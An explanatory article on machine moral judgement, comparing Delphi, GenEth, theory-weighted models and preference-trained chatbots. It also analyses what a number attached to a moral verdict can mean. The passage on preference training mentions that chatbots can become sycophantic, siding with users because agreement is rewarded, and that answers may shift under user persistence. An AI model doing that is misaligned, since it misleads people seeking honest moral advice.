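# Machine moral judgement: graded answers to everyday ethical questions and learning from disagreement

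## What a moral verdict system is and what it claims to report

Delphi is a computer program that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral judgement of it. It answers "it's wrong" for "killing a bear" and "killing a bear to please a child", but "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues present these answers in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* to show that the program can handle small changes of context. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained it on 1.7 million examples drawn from ordinary people's moral judgements. It extends the patterns in those examples to new descriptions, without any hand-written rules about bears or children.

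Delphi is a *verdict system*, a program that takes a description of an act or situation and returns a moral judgement of it. A general-purpose chatbot becomes one whenever somebody asks it whether they were wrong to do something. The judgement, such as "wrong" or "okay", is the *verdict*. A *rationale* is the set of reasons stated in support of a verdict, whether or not they produced it. Delphi gives verdicts without rationales. Most people will supply their own for the bear examples (a child's life outweighs a bear's, but a child's amusement does not) and can easily forget that the program didn't give one.

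A *rater* is a person whose moral judgement of a case researchers collect as data. A *label* is the recorded judgement, which researchers use to train or test a system. Delphi's raters were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and most of them were educated, white and American. The label for a described act is "positive", "negative" or "discretionary" (up to the individual), and it comes with a short phrase such as "it's rude". The set of labels limits what a rater can express. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) class eating apples as discretionary in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the earlier and longer account of the system. To get a simple two-way score, they merged "discretionary" with "positive", so a kind act and a morally neutral one received the same label.

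### From examples to probabilities

Delphi is built on a language model, a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next or fill a gap. These probabilities depend on adjustable numerical settings called parameters, of which Delphi has about 11 billion. Training sets the parameters. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the text that actually occurred, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that text more probable. After enough repetitions on enough text, the model's predictions reflect grammar and a good deal of common knowledge.

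Training on labelled examples uses the same loop with different data. Each example pairs a situation with a label, such as "running the blender at 5am" with "it's rude", and the algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model tends to produce the recorded label. The algorithm treats the recorded label as the right answer, so it fits the model to the raters' mistakes as closely as to their correct judgements.

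Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower task, so that it can use what it learned from general text. Delphi started from a model already tuned to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgement often depends on common-sense knowledge. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that the child could get an electric shock.

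A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. It typically computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities, usually by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the scores for "negative", "discretionary" and "positive" are 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier outputs "negative", and 67% is its confidence in that label.

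The 67% measures how strongly one trained model favours one label over two others. It doesn't come from polling people, and it doesn't measure how bad the act is. The name given to a score can obscure this. In an experiment on story writing, Jiang and colleagues took Delphi's three class scores for each possible continuation of a story and subtracted the negative score from the positive one. They called the difference a moral acceptability score, which suggests a degree of goodness.

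### Two readings of the same answer

"It's wrong" can be taken in two ways. On the *descriptive reading* it is a prediction of what certain people would say. On the *normative reading* it is a claim about what is right or wrong. The 2021 paper illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences: "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". A survey could establish the first. It could not establish the second without some further argument that what people think is a guide to what is so. (Social scientists also use "normative" for whatever most people in a population do. In that sense smoking in enclosed spaces was once normative in much of the world, which is no argument that it was right.)

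Delphi's builders intend its answers to be read as descriptive. They compare its output to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the dominant answers by country or region. The social scientists who run the survey don't endorse those answers by reporting them. The comparison is fair as a statement of purpose, but a survey result comes with a population and a percentage, while Delphi's "It's wrong" has neither and is worded as a normative claim. To read it as intended, a user has to add something like "according to most of the American crowdworkers behind the training data". The builders did warn users of the public demo that its answers were for research only, and they acknowledge that people tend to read intentions into machine-written text.

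What counts as an error also depends on the choice of reading. Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India "normal", which Jiang and colleagues list as a failure because people there consider the practice unclean and offensive. The answer is wrong as a report of Indian opinion, but it may well be accurate as a prediction of what the American raters would have said. On the normative reading, neither population's opinion determines whether using the left hand is wrong.

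Delphi's builders do not limit themselves to describing people's moral opinions. They also test whether Delphi affirms the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for every social group, and they count any failure as bias, whatever the raters may have thought. They say openly that this standard is prescriptive and excludes, for example, the opinions of people who support slavery. The test is sensible, but it also suggests how hard it is to build such a system without deciding at some point which opinions are mistaken.

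The 2021 paper mentions, without adopting, one argument that descriptive findings could support normative ones. When many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, individual guesses are often far off, but their average tends to be closer to the truth. By analogy, the aggregate of many moral judgements might approach moral truth, if there is such a thing. This argument assumes that people's errors point in different directions and so cancel out when averaged. But a prejudice that most raters share shifts their judgements in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it, as the builders recognise when they discuss the limits of crowdsourced morality.

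### Rawls's procedure and reflective equilibrium

Delphi's builders present their system as following the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a much more demanding way to get from people's judgements to justified principles. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. His model is the study of inductive reasoning, in which one collects the judgements that sensible people actually make about evidence and looks for the rules that would produce them.

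Rawls begins by defining whose judgements count. A competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence, knows what an average person knows about the world, and knows the facts of the case. Such a judge looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for personal bias, and can imagine each interest at stake as though it were their own. Rawls does not define competence by the conclusions a person reaches, because the procedure later tests principles against those conclusions and would then be circular.

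A competent judge's judgement must also meet several conditions to count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain, and must not have reached the answer by deliberately applying an ethical theory. The judgement must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have mostly decided similar cases the same way. Rawls imagines a type of case that a third of the competent judges decide one way and a third the opposite way, while the rest do not know what to say. He excludes all of those judgements because he considers it unreasonable to trust a judgement that competent people dispute.

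A judgement that survives is a *considered judgement*. It states which interest should win, given the facts, but like one of Delphi's answers, it contains no reasons. The theorist looks for reasons in the next step by seeking an *explication*. This is a set of principles, expressible in ordinary language, such that anyone who applied them consciously and consistently would reach the same considered judgements, case by case. The principles should be few, because nothing is gained by having a separate one for each case.

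Matching the judgements is only the first test of a principle. It should also win the free agreement of competent judges after open discussion and help settle questions that still divide them. When it conflicts with some of the judgements it was supposed to explain, the judges should be willing to give up those judgements and keep the principle. In Rawls's example, people often condemn others for character traits they could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When someone points out that this breaks a rule they accept, they frequently keep the rule and withdraw the condemnation.

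Rawls made this kind of mutual correction central to his method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end state reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. For example, a person may believe that lying is wrong but see nothing wrong with a lie that spares a loved one's feelings. To resolve the conflict, the person can narrow the principle or decide on reflection that the kind lie was wrong, and the method does not fix in advance which. A narrow version of the method only adjusts principles to fit one's initial judgements. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, one also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and findings from other fields such as psychology and economics, so even firm convictions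 are open to revision.

The bottom-up procedure of 1951 already allowed some top-down correction, since the last of its tests lets a principle overrule a judgement. Delphi's builders simplify the history a little when they describe that correction as a change of mind twenty years later.

A system trained on crowd judgements carries out one part of the 1951 procedure, the search for a common pattern in many people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues concede that this is not reflective equilibrium, but even the resemblance to the 1951 procedure is looser than they suggest. They used existing datasets without access to the people who had labelled them, so they could not check anyone's competence in Rawls's sense. Raters judged short written descriptions, some based on advice columns and internet forums and some on made-up stories, whereas Rawls wanted real disputes with both sides heard. The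 pattern that training finds is spread across billions of parameters, in a form that nobody can read as a principle or debate. The 2021 paper leaves formulating principles to "a careful theorist".

An experimental version of Delphi combines the model's judgements with those from ten written moral rules, and a solver discards the judgements that fit worst with the rest. This can overturn a bad answer, but it doesn't change the rules or the trained model for the next case, whereas a person working towards reflective equilibrium revises their principles or convictions.

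### The birthday dinner

In an invented example, someone who is exhausted pretends to be ill to skip a friend's birthday dinner, and of 100 raters, 60 say "wrong" and 40 say "not wrong". The closest match among Delphi's published answers is about skipping work, which Delphi labels "bad" when you pretend to be sick and "okay" when you are sick.

Rawls's procedure could not use the dinner case, because it is hypothetical. If competent judges kept splitting 60 to 40 over real cases like it, those judgements would also be too unstable to use. The builders of a verdict system can hardly be so strict. People will type in this sort of question, and a system that declined every case on which raters divide would probably be of little use to them, so it returns a verdict. If the verdict is "wrong", it correctly reports what most of the raters said but leaves out that 40 of them disagreed. The vote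 alone does not show whether the verdict is also true as a claim about the lie itself.

It is unclear what a graded answer of 60%, which seems the obvious fix, would measure. It could be the share of people who object, the seriousness of the lie, or the chance that the lie is wrong at all. These can differ, since all 60 might think the lie wrong but trivial. Whoever builds the system must also decide how to use the other 40 people's answers in training. They could discard those answers as errors or treat them as evidence about the case, but then they would have to decide what the answers are evidence of.

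## How the systems turn a question into a verdict

### Scoring duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, build verdict systems that learn from ethicists rather than crowds. Their first, MedEthEx, advised on medical dilemmas, such as whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try once more to change the patient's mind. Its successor, GenEth, applies the method to any field for which ethicists can supply cases. Both programs follow W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. Each duty counts wherever it applies, but any of them can be outweighed by another. Ross thought that no general rule could determine which duty should prevail, but the Andersons try to extract such a rule from cases on which ethicists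 agree.

GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) cannot read a question in plain English, so an ethicist first has to translate each case into numbers. Every option in a dilemma gets an integer for each duty, positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program builds its list of duties from the ethicist's descriptions rather than starting with an existing list, such as Ross's. If the better option has more of some feature, such as respect for a person's autonomy, the program adds a duty to maximise that feature. If the better option has less of a feature, such as harm, the program adds a duty to minimise it.

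Their worked example is a car that can take control away from its driver. Two of the cases involve only three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The scores below are in that order.

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better option | Better minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver changes lane to avoid an object, and the other lane is clear | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2) |
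| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Take | (0, 2, −2) |

The program learns from the differences in the last column, which are its positive examples. It also stores the reverse of each difference, such as (0, 0, −2), as a negative example. The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that accepts every positive example and no negative one.

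A rule in GenEth sets a minimum for the difference between two options' scores on each duty. GenEth starts with every minimum at −2, which is low enough to accept everything, and raises the minimums until the negative examples fail. For the first case, it only needs to raise the autonomy minimum to −1, so an option is better if its autonomy score is no more than 1 point below the other's. The case's difference of 2 passes, and its reverse, −2, fails.

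In the second case, taking control is the right answer, but the rule rejects it because it scores 2 points worse on autonomy, and accepts the wrong answer instead. No single set of minimums can handle both cases, so the program adds an alternative set. An option is now better if it is at least 1 point ahead on staying in lane, or if it is at most 1 point behind on staying in lane and at most 1 point behind on autonomy.

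In the third case, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. This adds two duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people, but the rule already gives the ethicists' answer, which is to leave the driver alone. In the fourth case, a bale of hay lies ahead, a vehicle is close behind, and sudden braking would cause a crash. Here the rule has to change, and GenEth extends it to accept any option that is at least 1 point better at preventing a collision. GenEth also limits the lane-and-autonomy clause, so that an option accepted under it can be no more than 3 points worse at preventing harm.

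Another case on the Andersons' list exposes a weakness in this four-case rule. A person is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. The ethicists say that the car should take control. Taking control scores 2 points worse on autonomy, 2 points better on preventing harm and the same on everything else, and that combination satisfies no part of the rule. Leaving the driver in control satisfies the rule, because a deficit of 2 points on harm is within the limit. This is partly a result of how the cases were scored. Leaving the driver in control gets −1 for harm when the car is about to hit a pedestrian but −2 in the case of the hay bale, and both options in the pedestrian case get 0 for preventing a collision. GenEth would have to revise its rule if this case were entered, but it depends on a person to think of entering it.

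The finished rules seem to do reasonably well on questions that ethicists choose. In one test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions (about 88%).

A split like the one over the birthday dinner would stop the program. Suppose the lie scores −1 for honesty and 1 for the tired guest's health, and attending scores 1 and −1. If one ethicist enters the lie as the better option and another enters it as the worse one, GenEth detects a contradiction, because two cases with identical scores cannot have opposite answers. The ethicists must then find a feature that distinguishes the cases, such as whether the friend was counting on this guest, or use a finer scale. If they still disagree, Anderson and Anderson think a machine should not be making the decision. They expect ethicists to agree on much of what autonomous machines will do. That may be true of cars and care robots,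 but the policy is a poor fit for a service that takes any moral question people type in.

### Learning from crowds

Delphi accepts plain language and needs nobody to score duties. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine four existing datasets:

- Social Chemistry takes situations from an advice column, two Reddit forums and a collection of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about them, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am".
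- ETHICS contributes one- or two-sentence scenarios that its makers chose because they were not divisive.
- Moral Stories consists of short narratives in which crowdworkers wrote one moral and one immoral way to reach the same goal.
- Social Bias Frames is a set of online posts with labels for offensive or lewd content. The Norm Bank treats saying or posting each one as the act to judge.

A fifth dataset supplies about 28,000 comparisons between pairs of situations, which Delphi's builders do not regard as part of its intended use.

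By Jiang and colleagues' counts, Social Chemistry supplies about 1.45 million of Delphi's 1.67 million training examples, and ETHICS only 21,000. Delphi's patterns of judgement therefore come mostly from Social Chemistry.

Templates turn this material into questions and answers. One example from Moral Stories is "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags". A second version adds that Mike failed a big test at school and is frustrated, and a third adds that he wants to release his frustration physically. Each version also appears as a question, which makes six training examples, all with the answer "It's fine". The builders also vary the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") so that Delphi does not depend too much on one phrasing.

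Another 478,000 examples are statements to accept or reject. A partly automatic procedure takes a rule of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", reverses it to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and attaches the answer "no, it is kind".

The 1.7 million training examples therefore come from a much smaller number of separate human decisions. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, and each one yields about five examples on average. The free-text answers also contain less human judgement than they might appear to, because only those from Social Chemistry use the raters' own wording, such as "rude" or "kind". In the three smaller datasets, the builders derived the answers from the class labels, in two cases by sampling from a handwritten list of phrases.

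Delphi began as Google's T5, a model that takes in text and produces text. Researchers had already trained the largest version, T5-11B, on six sets of common-sense questions and named the result UNICORN. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours to produce Delphi. A version that skipped the common-sense training was just as accurate when answers were sorted into three classes, and 0.2 points less accurate when they were sorted into two. The Norm Bank apparently had enough moral examples to make the earlier training mostly unnecessary, at least on test questions that resembled the training ones.

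Delphi's free-text phrases can express distinctions that its three classes do not. For example, Delphi labels driving a friend to the airport without bringing your licence "irresponsible" and doing it in a stolen car "bad". But the phrases don't form a scale, and some are odd, such as "rude" for mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour.

### How accurate Delphi was

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi answered correctly on 92.8% of examples that were not in its training data. They took a random sample of situations and statements and had three crowdworkers judge whether Delphi's phrase for each was plausible, with the majority deciding. Delphi passed on 91.2% of the situations and 94.3% of the statements, and the overall figure matches the average of the two. This test is easier to pass than one that compares Delphi's verdicts with people's own, because someone who accepts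 "it's okay" as plausible might not have chosen it unprompted.

The builders also compared Delphi's class with the recorded class automatically. For situations, the two agreed 80.4% of the time on three classes. Merging "positive" with "discretionary" raised agreement to 93.5%, so about two thirds of the three-class errors were confusions between the good and the merely permissible. A program that always gave the most common label would have scored 40.6% on three classes and 66.1% on two. Delphi clearly learned a great deal about the dataset by either measure, but 80.4% better indicates how well it reproduces the distinctions that raters could make.

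Delphi did much of that learning from few examples. In one experiment, it scored 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 1,400, and 93.2% after training on the full set. The variety of the examples also mattered. Delphi scored 89.7% when trained on a mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and acts with context ("speaking loudly in a library"), compared with 87.1% when trained on a set of simple acts seven times as large.

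Delphi's builders wrote 259 test cases by hand to see whether it could follow unfamiliar changes of context. They started from a plain act and added or altered details. Mowing the lawn late at night is "rude", for example, but "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi was right on 88.7% of these cases. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 75.4% with three worked examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty. The builders quote a lead of 16.1 points, which is based on GPT-3's lower score. When an added detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction, and agreement was 74.5% when the size of the change was also counted. This is good evidence that Delphi does more than match keywords, although its builders also chose the details.

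In the later article, Jiang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 79.5% on the Norm Bank, about 13 points below Delphi, and took this as a sign that language models need explicit moral teaching. The comparison is now out of date, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and several generations of models have followed it.

Even at the time, the gap was hard to interpret, because Delphi had trained on about 1.4 million examples in the same format as the test and GPT-4 had seen none. Including thirty examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on the two-way sorting of situations from 52.3% to 68.9%. Some of Delphi's lead probably reflected familiarity with how these raters sort and phrase their judgements, which helps in predicting them but is not the same as better moral sense.

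### Combining the crowd with written rules

Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that few people would. It put "mass genocide for greater good" in the neutral class, along with eating apples. The builders tried to correct such mistakes by adding better data in a later version called Delphi+. Delphi-Hybrid, the experimental version with ten written rules, keeps the trained model unchanged.

The program first uses GPT-3 to paraphrase the event, for instance as "mass genocide in the name of the greater good". It then splits the event into parts at words such as "for", "because" and "if", which here gives "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts separately.

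The program next applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Gert tried to set down the moral system that thoughtful people use implicitly in everyday decisions. A computer cannot easily apply "do not kill" to a sentence that never mentions killing, so the program uses COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge. COMET generates likely facts about the event, such as what the person wanted, what they needed beforehand and how others would see them. The program counts the morally significant words in these inferences and feeds the counts to its rules. For example, one rule returns "neutral" if protecting consciousness features more strongly than killing, on the grounds that saving lives may justify a killing.

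Each judgement, from Delphi or from a rule, becomes a node in a graph, with the value positive, neutral or negative. The program draws a link between any two nodes that are logically inconsistent. It then has to choose which nodes to keep, and this is a maximum-satisfiability problem: when a set of conditions cannot all hold at once, find the choice that satisfies as many as possible, counting some for more than others. In symbols, the solver maximises

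Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ, with *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps node *i* and 0 if it discards it, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of the node. The second sum runs over the linked pairs, and the condition means that a pair earns its point only if the solver discards at least one of the two nodes. Delphi's judgements of the original event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its judgements of the parts have a weight of 1, as do the rules. The builders picked these weights because they worked well on development data.

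Suppose Delphi's neutral judgement on genocide is inconsistent with five others that the solver keeps. Keeping the neutral judgement too adds its weight of 3 to the score, while discarding it adds 5, one point for each conflict settled, so the solver discards it. With only two conflicts, the solver would have kept it. The program then takes a majority vote among the remaining nodes.

For "mass genocide for greater good" the graph has eleven nodes. Delphi's answer to the original wording is neutral and its answer to "achieve a greater good" is positive. The other nine are negative: two paraphrases, "mass genocide" by itself, and six applications of the rules. The final verdict is correctly negative. A simple vote would have given the same result, so in this example the improvement comes from asking more questions, and the solver adds little beyond identifying which answers were inconsistent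 with the rest.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on strongly charged questions that users had put to the public demo and that were difficult for Delphi, but 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank questions. The builders describe the gain as sizeable and the loss as minimal, but ordinary questions are presumably far more common. If every error counts equally, Delphi-Hybrid is more accurate overall only when more than about 35% of the questions are of the difficult kind. The case for it therefore has to be that some errors matter much more than others. An accuracy score does not measure this, but calling genocide a matter of personal discretion is surely worse than misjudging several questions about lawnmowers.

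A system can also learn moral theory during training. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) fine-tuned three language models on examples: one for utilitarianism, which judges acts by the well-being they produce; one for duty-based ethics; and one for virtue ethics, which focuses on character. Each model scores the available options. The program divides each model's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, so that no theory dominates merely because its numbers are larger. It then weights the theories by how likely each is to be correct (equally, in this experiment) and adds up the weighted scores.

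When there are only two options, dividing by the standard deviation makes a faint preference count as much as a strong one. If one model scores the options 10 and 0, the standard deviation is 5 and the scores become 2 and 0. If another scores them 0.6 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the scores become 12 and 10. The gap is 2 both times, so the procedure reduces to a vote among three theories. Each model also only approximates its theory. Takeshita and colleagues point out that non-specialist crowdworkers produced the training data, and that for utilitarianism they rated the well-being of one person in the story, although the theory requires counting everyone affected.

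### Asking a general chatbot

A general chatbot has no list of duties or fixed set of moral classes. Someone can type in the story of the birthday dinner and get back a verdict, a list of considerations, a question about the friendship or a draft apology. The response depends on several stages of training and on instructions the user may never see.

Developers first train the model on text containing an enormous amount of moral opinion, but this gives it no settled way of answering. At this point it might continue the dinner story as a novel or as a thread of angry forum replies. Developers then fine-tune it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully, and it learns to treat the story as a request for advice.

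Preference training comes next. People, or other models standing in for them, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In a common version of the method, developers use these choices to train a second model that gives any answer a score *r*, set so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers more often.

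Delphi's raters judged acts, whereas the people who compare chatbot answers judge whole replies, including tone, length and tact. A rater might think the dinner lie was wrong and still prefer the reply that tells an exhausted person the lie was understandable. Training on many such choices would make the chatbot more lenient, even if no one had decided that white lies are acceptable. It can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user because users reward agreement.

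Developers use written principles to counter some of these effects. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, mostly describes values and the reasons for them, and absolutely prohibits only a short list of extreme cases. Anthropic uses the document in training, partly by having Claude write example answers and rank possible responses in light of it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, with uncertainty about which moral theory is right, and to take intuitions seriously as evidence even when no theory explains them.

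The constitution also sets a stricter standard of honesty for Claude than most people set for themselves. Claude is not supposed to tell even the white lies that smooth social life, such as pretending to like a present. This standard covers Claude's own statements, so it does not settle whether an exhausted guest may pretend to be ill. However, a model that has learned to avoid telling white lies may judge other people's more harshly, and only testing could show whether it does.

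The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* put more emphasis on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Within those limits, the same model can give different answers to the dinner question. A company that runs an etiquette app could tell it to reply in one word, and a counselling service could tell it not to pass judgement. Without such instructions, OpenAI's default on contested questions is to describe the main views fairly. OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter users or simply agree with them.

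These documents are evidence of what the developers want. Neither company claims that training reliably produces that result, so readers cannot be sure from a principle how a chatbot will answer.

### What an outsider can inspect and correct

GenEth is the easiest of these systems to check. Its whole rule fits in a few lines, and each clause can be traced to the cases that produced it. An outsider who objects to the rule can add a case, and one who objects to a case can dispute its scores, such as the −1 for hitting a pedestrian. The program then finds a new rule that fits all the cases. These checks depend on ethicists translating each case into numbers, and a critic who thinks the integers miss what matters about a case can't express that objection within the system.

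Delphi's builders have released its code, its trained models and, on request for research, the Norm Bank, so anyone with the skill can search the data for bad labels or run the model on thousands of questions. But it is hard to connect a particular verdict to the data, because every example adjusted the same 11 billion parameters and no single one explains the result. Correcting a mistake means adding examples and training again, which may not remove the mistake and may change other answers.

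Delphi-Hybrid makes part of this visible. A critic can read the competing judgements about genocide, see which ones the solver rejected, and change a rule or a weight without retraining anything. The judgements from Delphi remain as opaque as before, and the main ones are hard to overrule because they carry a weight of 3. Takeshita and colleagues' system allows a similar partial check, since a user can see how each theory's model scored the options before the program combined the scores.

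Outsiders can read a commercial chatbot's published principles, but usually not its preference data, its parameters or the hidden instructions of a particular product. They can still test it by asking many questions. When a model's parameters are published, outsiders can do more, such as train it further if they have enough computing power, but the parameters are no easier to interpret than Delphi's.

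Unlike GenEth and Delphi, a chatbot lets the user correct it in conversation. The user can point out a misunderstanding, add a fact about the situation or argue with the verdict, and the answer may change at once. The correction normally applies only to that conversation and does not change the model for other users. The answer may also change because the user persisted rather than because of the argument.

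## Five things a number on a moral answer can mean

If a system answers the birthday-dinner question with "wrong, 0.6", the guest who asked could read the number in at least five ways, and what would make it correct depends on the reading.

It could be the *severity* of the lie, meaning how seriously wrong the lie is, if it is wrong. A severity needs a scale with fixed ends. If 0 is harmless and 1 is murder, then 0.6 is absurdly high for a lie about feeling ill. If 1 is the worst thing a guest can do to a host, 0.6 may be about right. (All this assumes that people can measure severity, which is far from obvious.)

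The number could be an *agreement share*, the proportion of a stated population that would give a certain verdict. Then 0.6 is correct if 60% of those people would call the lie wrong. The share depends on who those people are and which answers they can choose from. In the invented poll, 60 of 100 raters chose "wrong" over "not wrong". If the choices had been "dishonest", "unkind" and "fine", the same people might have split 30, 30 and 40, making "fine" the most popular answer.

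A *credence* is how probable someone thinks it is that the act is wrong. It belongs to a particular person, so the guest would have to ask whose it is. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a book about how to act when unsure what morality requires, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) distinguish the credence a person has from the one they ought to have. A figure of 0.6 can describe someone's state of mind accurately even if the arguments justify much more confidence, or much less. Some of the doubt may be about ordinary facts, such as whether the friend will find out, and some may be about morality itself. In one of the book's examples, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in each case but not whether she is obliged to give it away.

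*Model confidence* is the probability a model gives its own output label. Testing whether the model is right on about 60% of the answers to which it gives 0.6 is more useful than checking that the software calculated the number correctly. "Right" here normally means that the answer matches the label people recorded.

Finally, 0.6 could express the *balance of reasons*, which is how far the reasons for or against an act outweigh those on the other side. If honesty and the friend's feelings weigh 6 against the lie and exhaustion weighs 4 in its favour, the case against has 60% of the total weight. It would also have 60% if the weights were 60 and 40, although much more would be at stake. The difference between the two sides, which grows from 2 to 20, is much closer to severity. MacAskill and colleagues use "severity of wrongness" and the strength of reasons for the same concept, so anyone who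 reports a balance of reasons should say whether it is a ratio or a difference.

### Cases that separate the readings

Almost everyone would agree that jumping a queue at a bakery is wrong, but almost no one would call it serious. Its agreement share is close to 1 and its severity is close to the minimum. People disagree about whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong at all, but if it is, it is a serious wrong, because it contributes to suffering on an enormous scale. A single "wrongness" score could easily put both acts in the middle and misdescribe them both.

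Model confidence can be low even when people would all agree. For example, people would quickly agree that it is wrong for a man to take a wheel off a stranger's wheelchair to repair his shopping trolley. But a model trained mostly on disputes between friends, relatives and colleagues might give "wrong" a probability only slightly above 0.5, because few of its training examples are similar.

Models can also be confident about cases that are difficult for people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models a set of highly ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang's leader when nothing else will save the hostages. They put each dilemma to each model 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options, and took the share of answers favouring an option as the model's probability of choosing it. For 19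 of the 22 models, the median probability of choosing the option that breaks a moral rule was below one half. For newer releases it tended to be below a quarter, whereas an earlier study had found probabilities around one half.

Credence and severity also vary independently. MacAskill and colleagues point out that someone may doubt that they have a strong reason to let their own child die to save a stranger's two children, yet be quite sure that they have a weak reason to satisfy their whims. They use such cases to argue against a simple form of non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express desires rather than beliefs. A desire has only one strength, so if that strength represents how sure a person is, it cannot also represent how important the matter is. They regard this problem as difficult for non-cognitivists, but perhaps not impossible to solve. A system that attaches a single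 number to each verdict has the same problem, but its builders can fix it more easily by adding a second number.

The guest may know that 60% of people would condemn the lie and still be 95% sure that those people are mistaken. The guest may also be certain that the reasons against the lie outweigh the reasons for it by only 6 to 4, and so have a credence of 1 that the lie is wrong.

### What the data keep and what training discards

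*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset behind most of Delphi's training examples, keeps these quantities apart. Crowdworkers broke each rule of thumb into its parts and answered a series of questions about it. Three of the questions about an action use five-step scales. Workers answered each one separately, so any entry in one column can go with any entry in another.

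| How good or bad the action is | How many people probably agree | How much cultural pressure there is |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Almost no one (about 1%) | Strong pressure against |
| Bad | About 5–25% | Pressure against |
| Expected or OK | About 50% | Discretionary |
| Good | About 75–90% | Pressure for |
| Very good | More than 90% | Strong pressure for |

The instructions to workers complicate reading the scales as measures of severity, agreement share and social pressure. On the question about good and bad, workers choose the step that best matches the judgement already in the rule, not their own opinion. A worker who disagrees with the rule can show it only by giving a low figure for agreement. That figure is one person's guess about what "people" think, not a count. The agreement scale also has gaps, and the 60% who object to the dinner lie fall into one. A worker who guessed that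 share exactly would have to round it to "about 50%", which the instructions describe as controversial.

The scale can't distinguish the severity of acts beyond a fairly low point. Its worst rating, "very bad", covers spiteful, malicious or insulting acts such as slashing tyres, so murder can't score any worse than that.

Even so, Forbes and colleagues found that people feel little pressure about some morally charged actions and strong pressure to do or avoid some morally neutral ones. Pressure tends to match a judgement that most people would accept, but controversial judgements come with all levels of pressure.

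In one graph, Forbes and colleagues combine the judgement and agreement scales again. They code judgement from −2 to 2 and agreement from 0 to 4, then multiply the two. A rule that calls queue-jumping bad, with almost universal agreement, gets −1 × 4 = −4. A rule that calls eating factory-farmed meat very bad, with about half of people agreeing, gets −2 × 2 = −4. The product can therefore be the same for a minor offence that almost everyone condemns and a serious one that divides people. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that strict statisticians would object to this arithmetic, and say they use the graph only as an illustration.

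The original answers are still available in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, titled *social chemestry 101*, which has separate columns for judgement, agreement and pressure. For Delphi, however, Jiang and colleagues took only the action, the situation, the phrase expressing the judgement and a three-way class based on the good-or-bad scale. They do not list agreement or pressure among the labels. Reducing the scale from five steps to three classes also put littering, an example of "bad", in the same class as slashing tyres. Delphi's training therefore included no direct information about which rules were controversial, and only the wording of the phrases indicated how serious a breach was.

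### Two kinds of doubt in one probability

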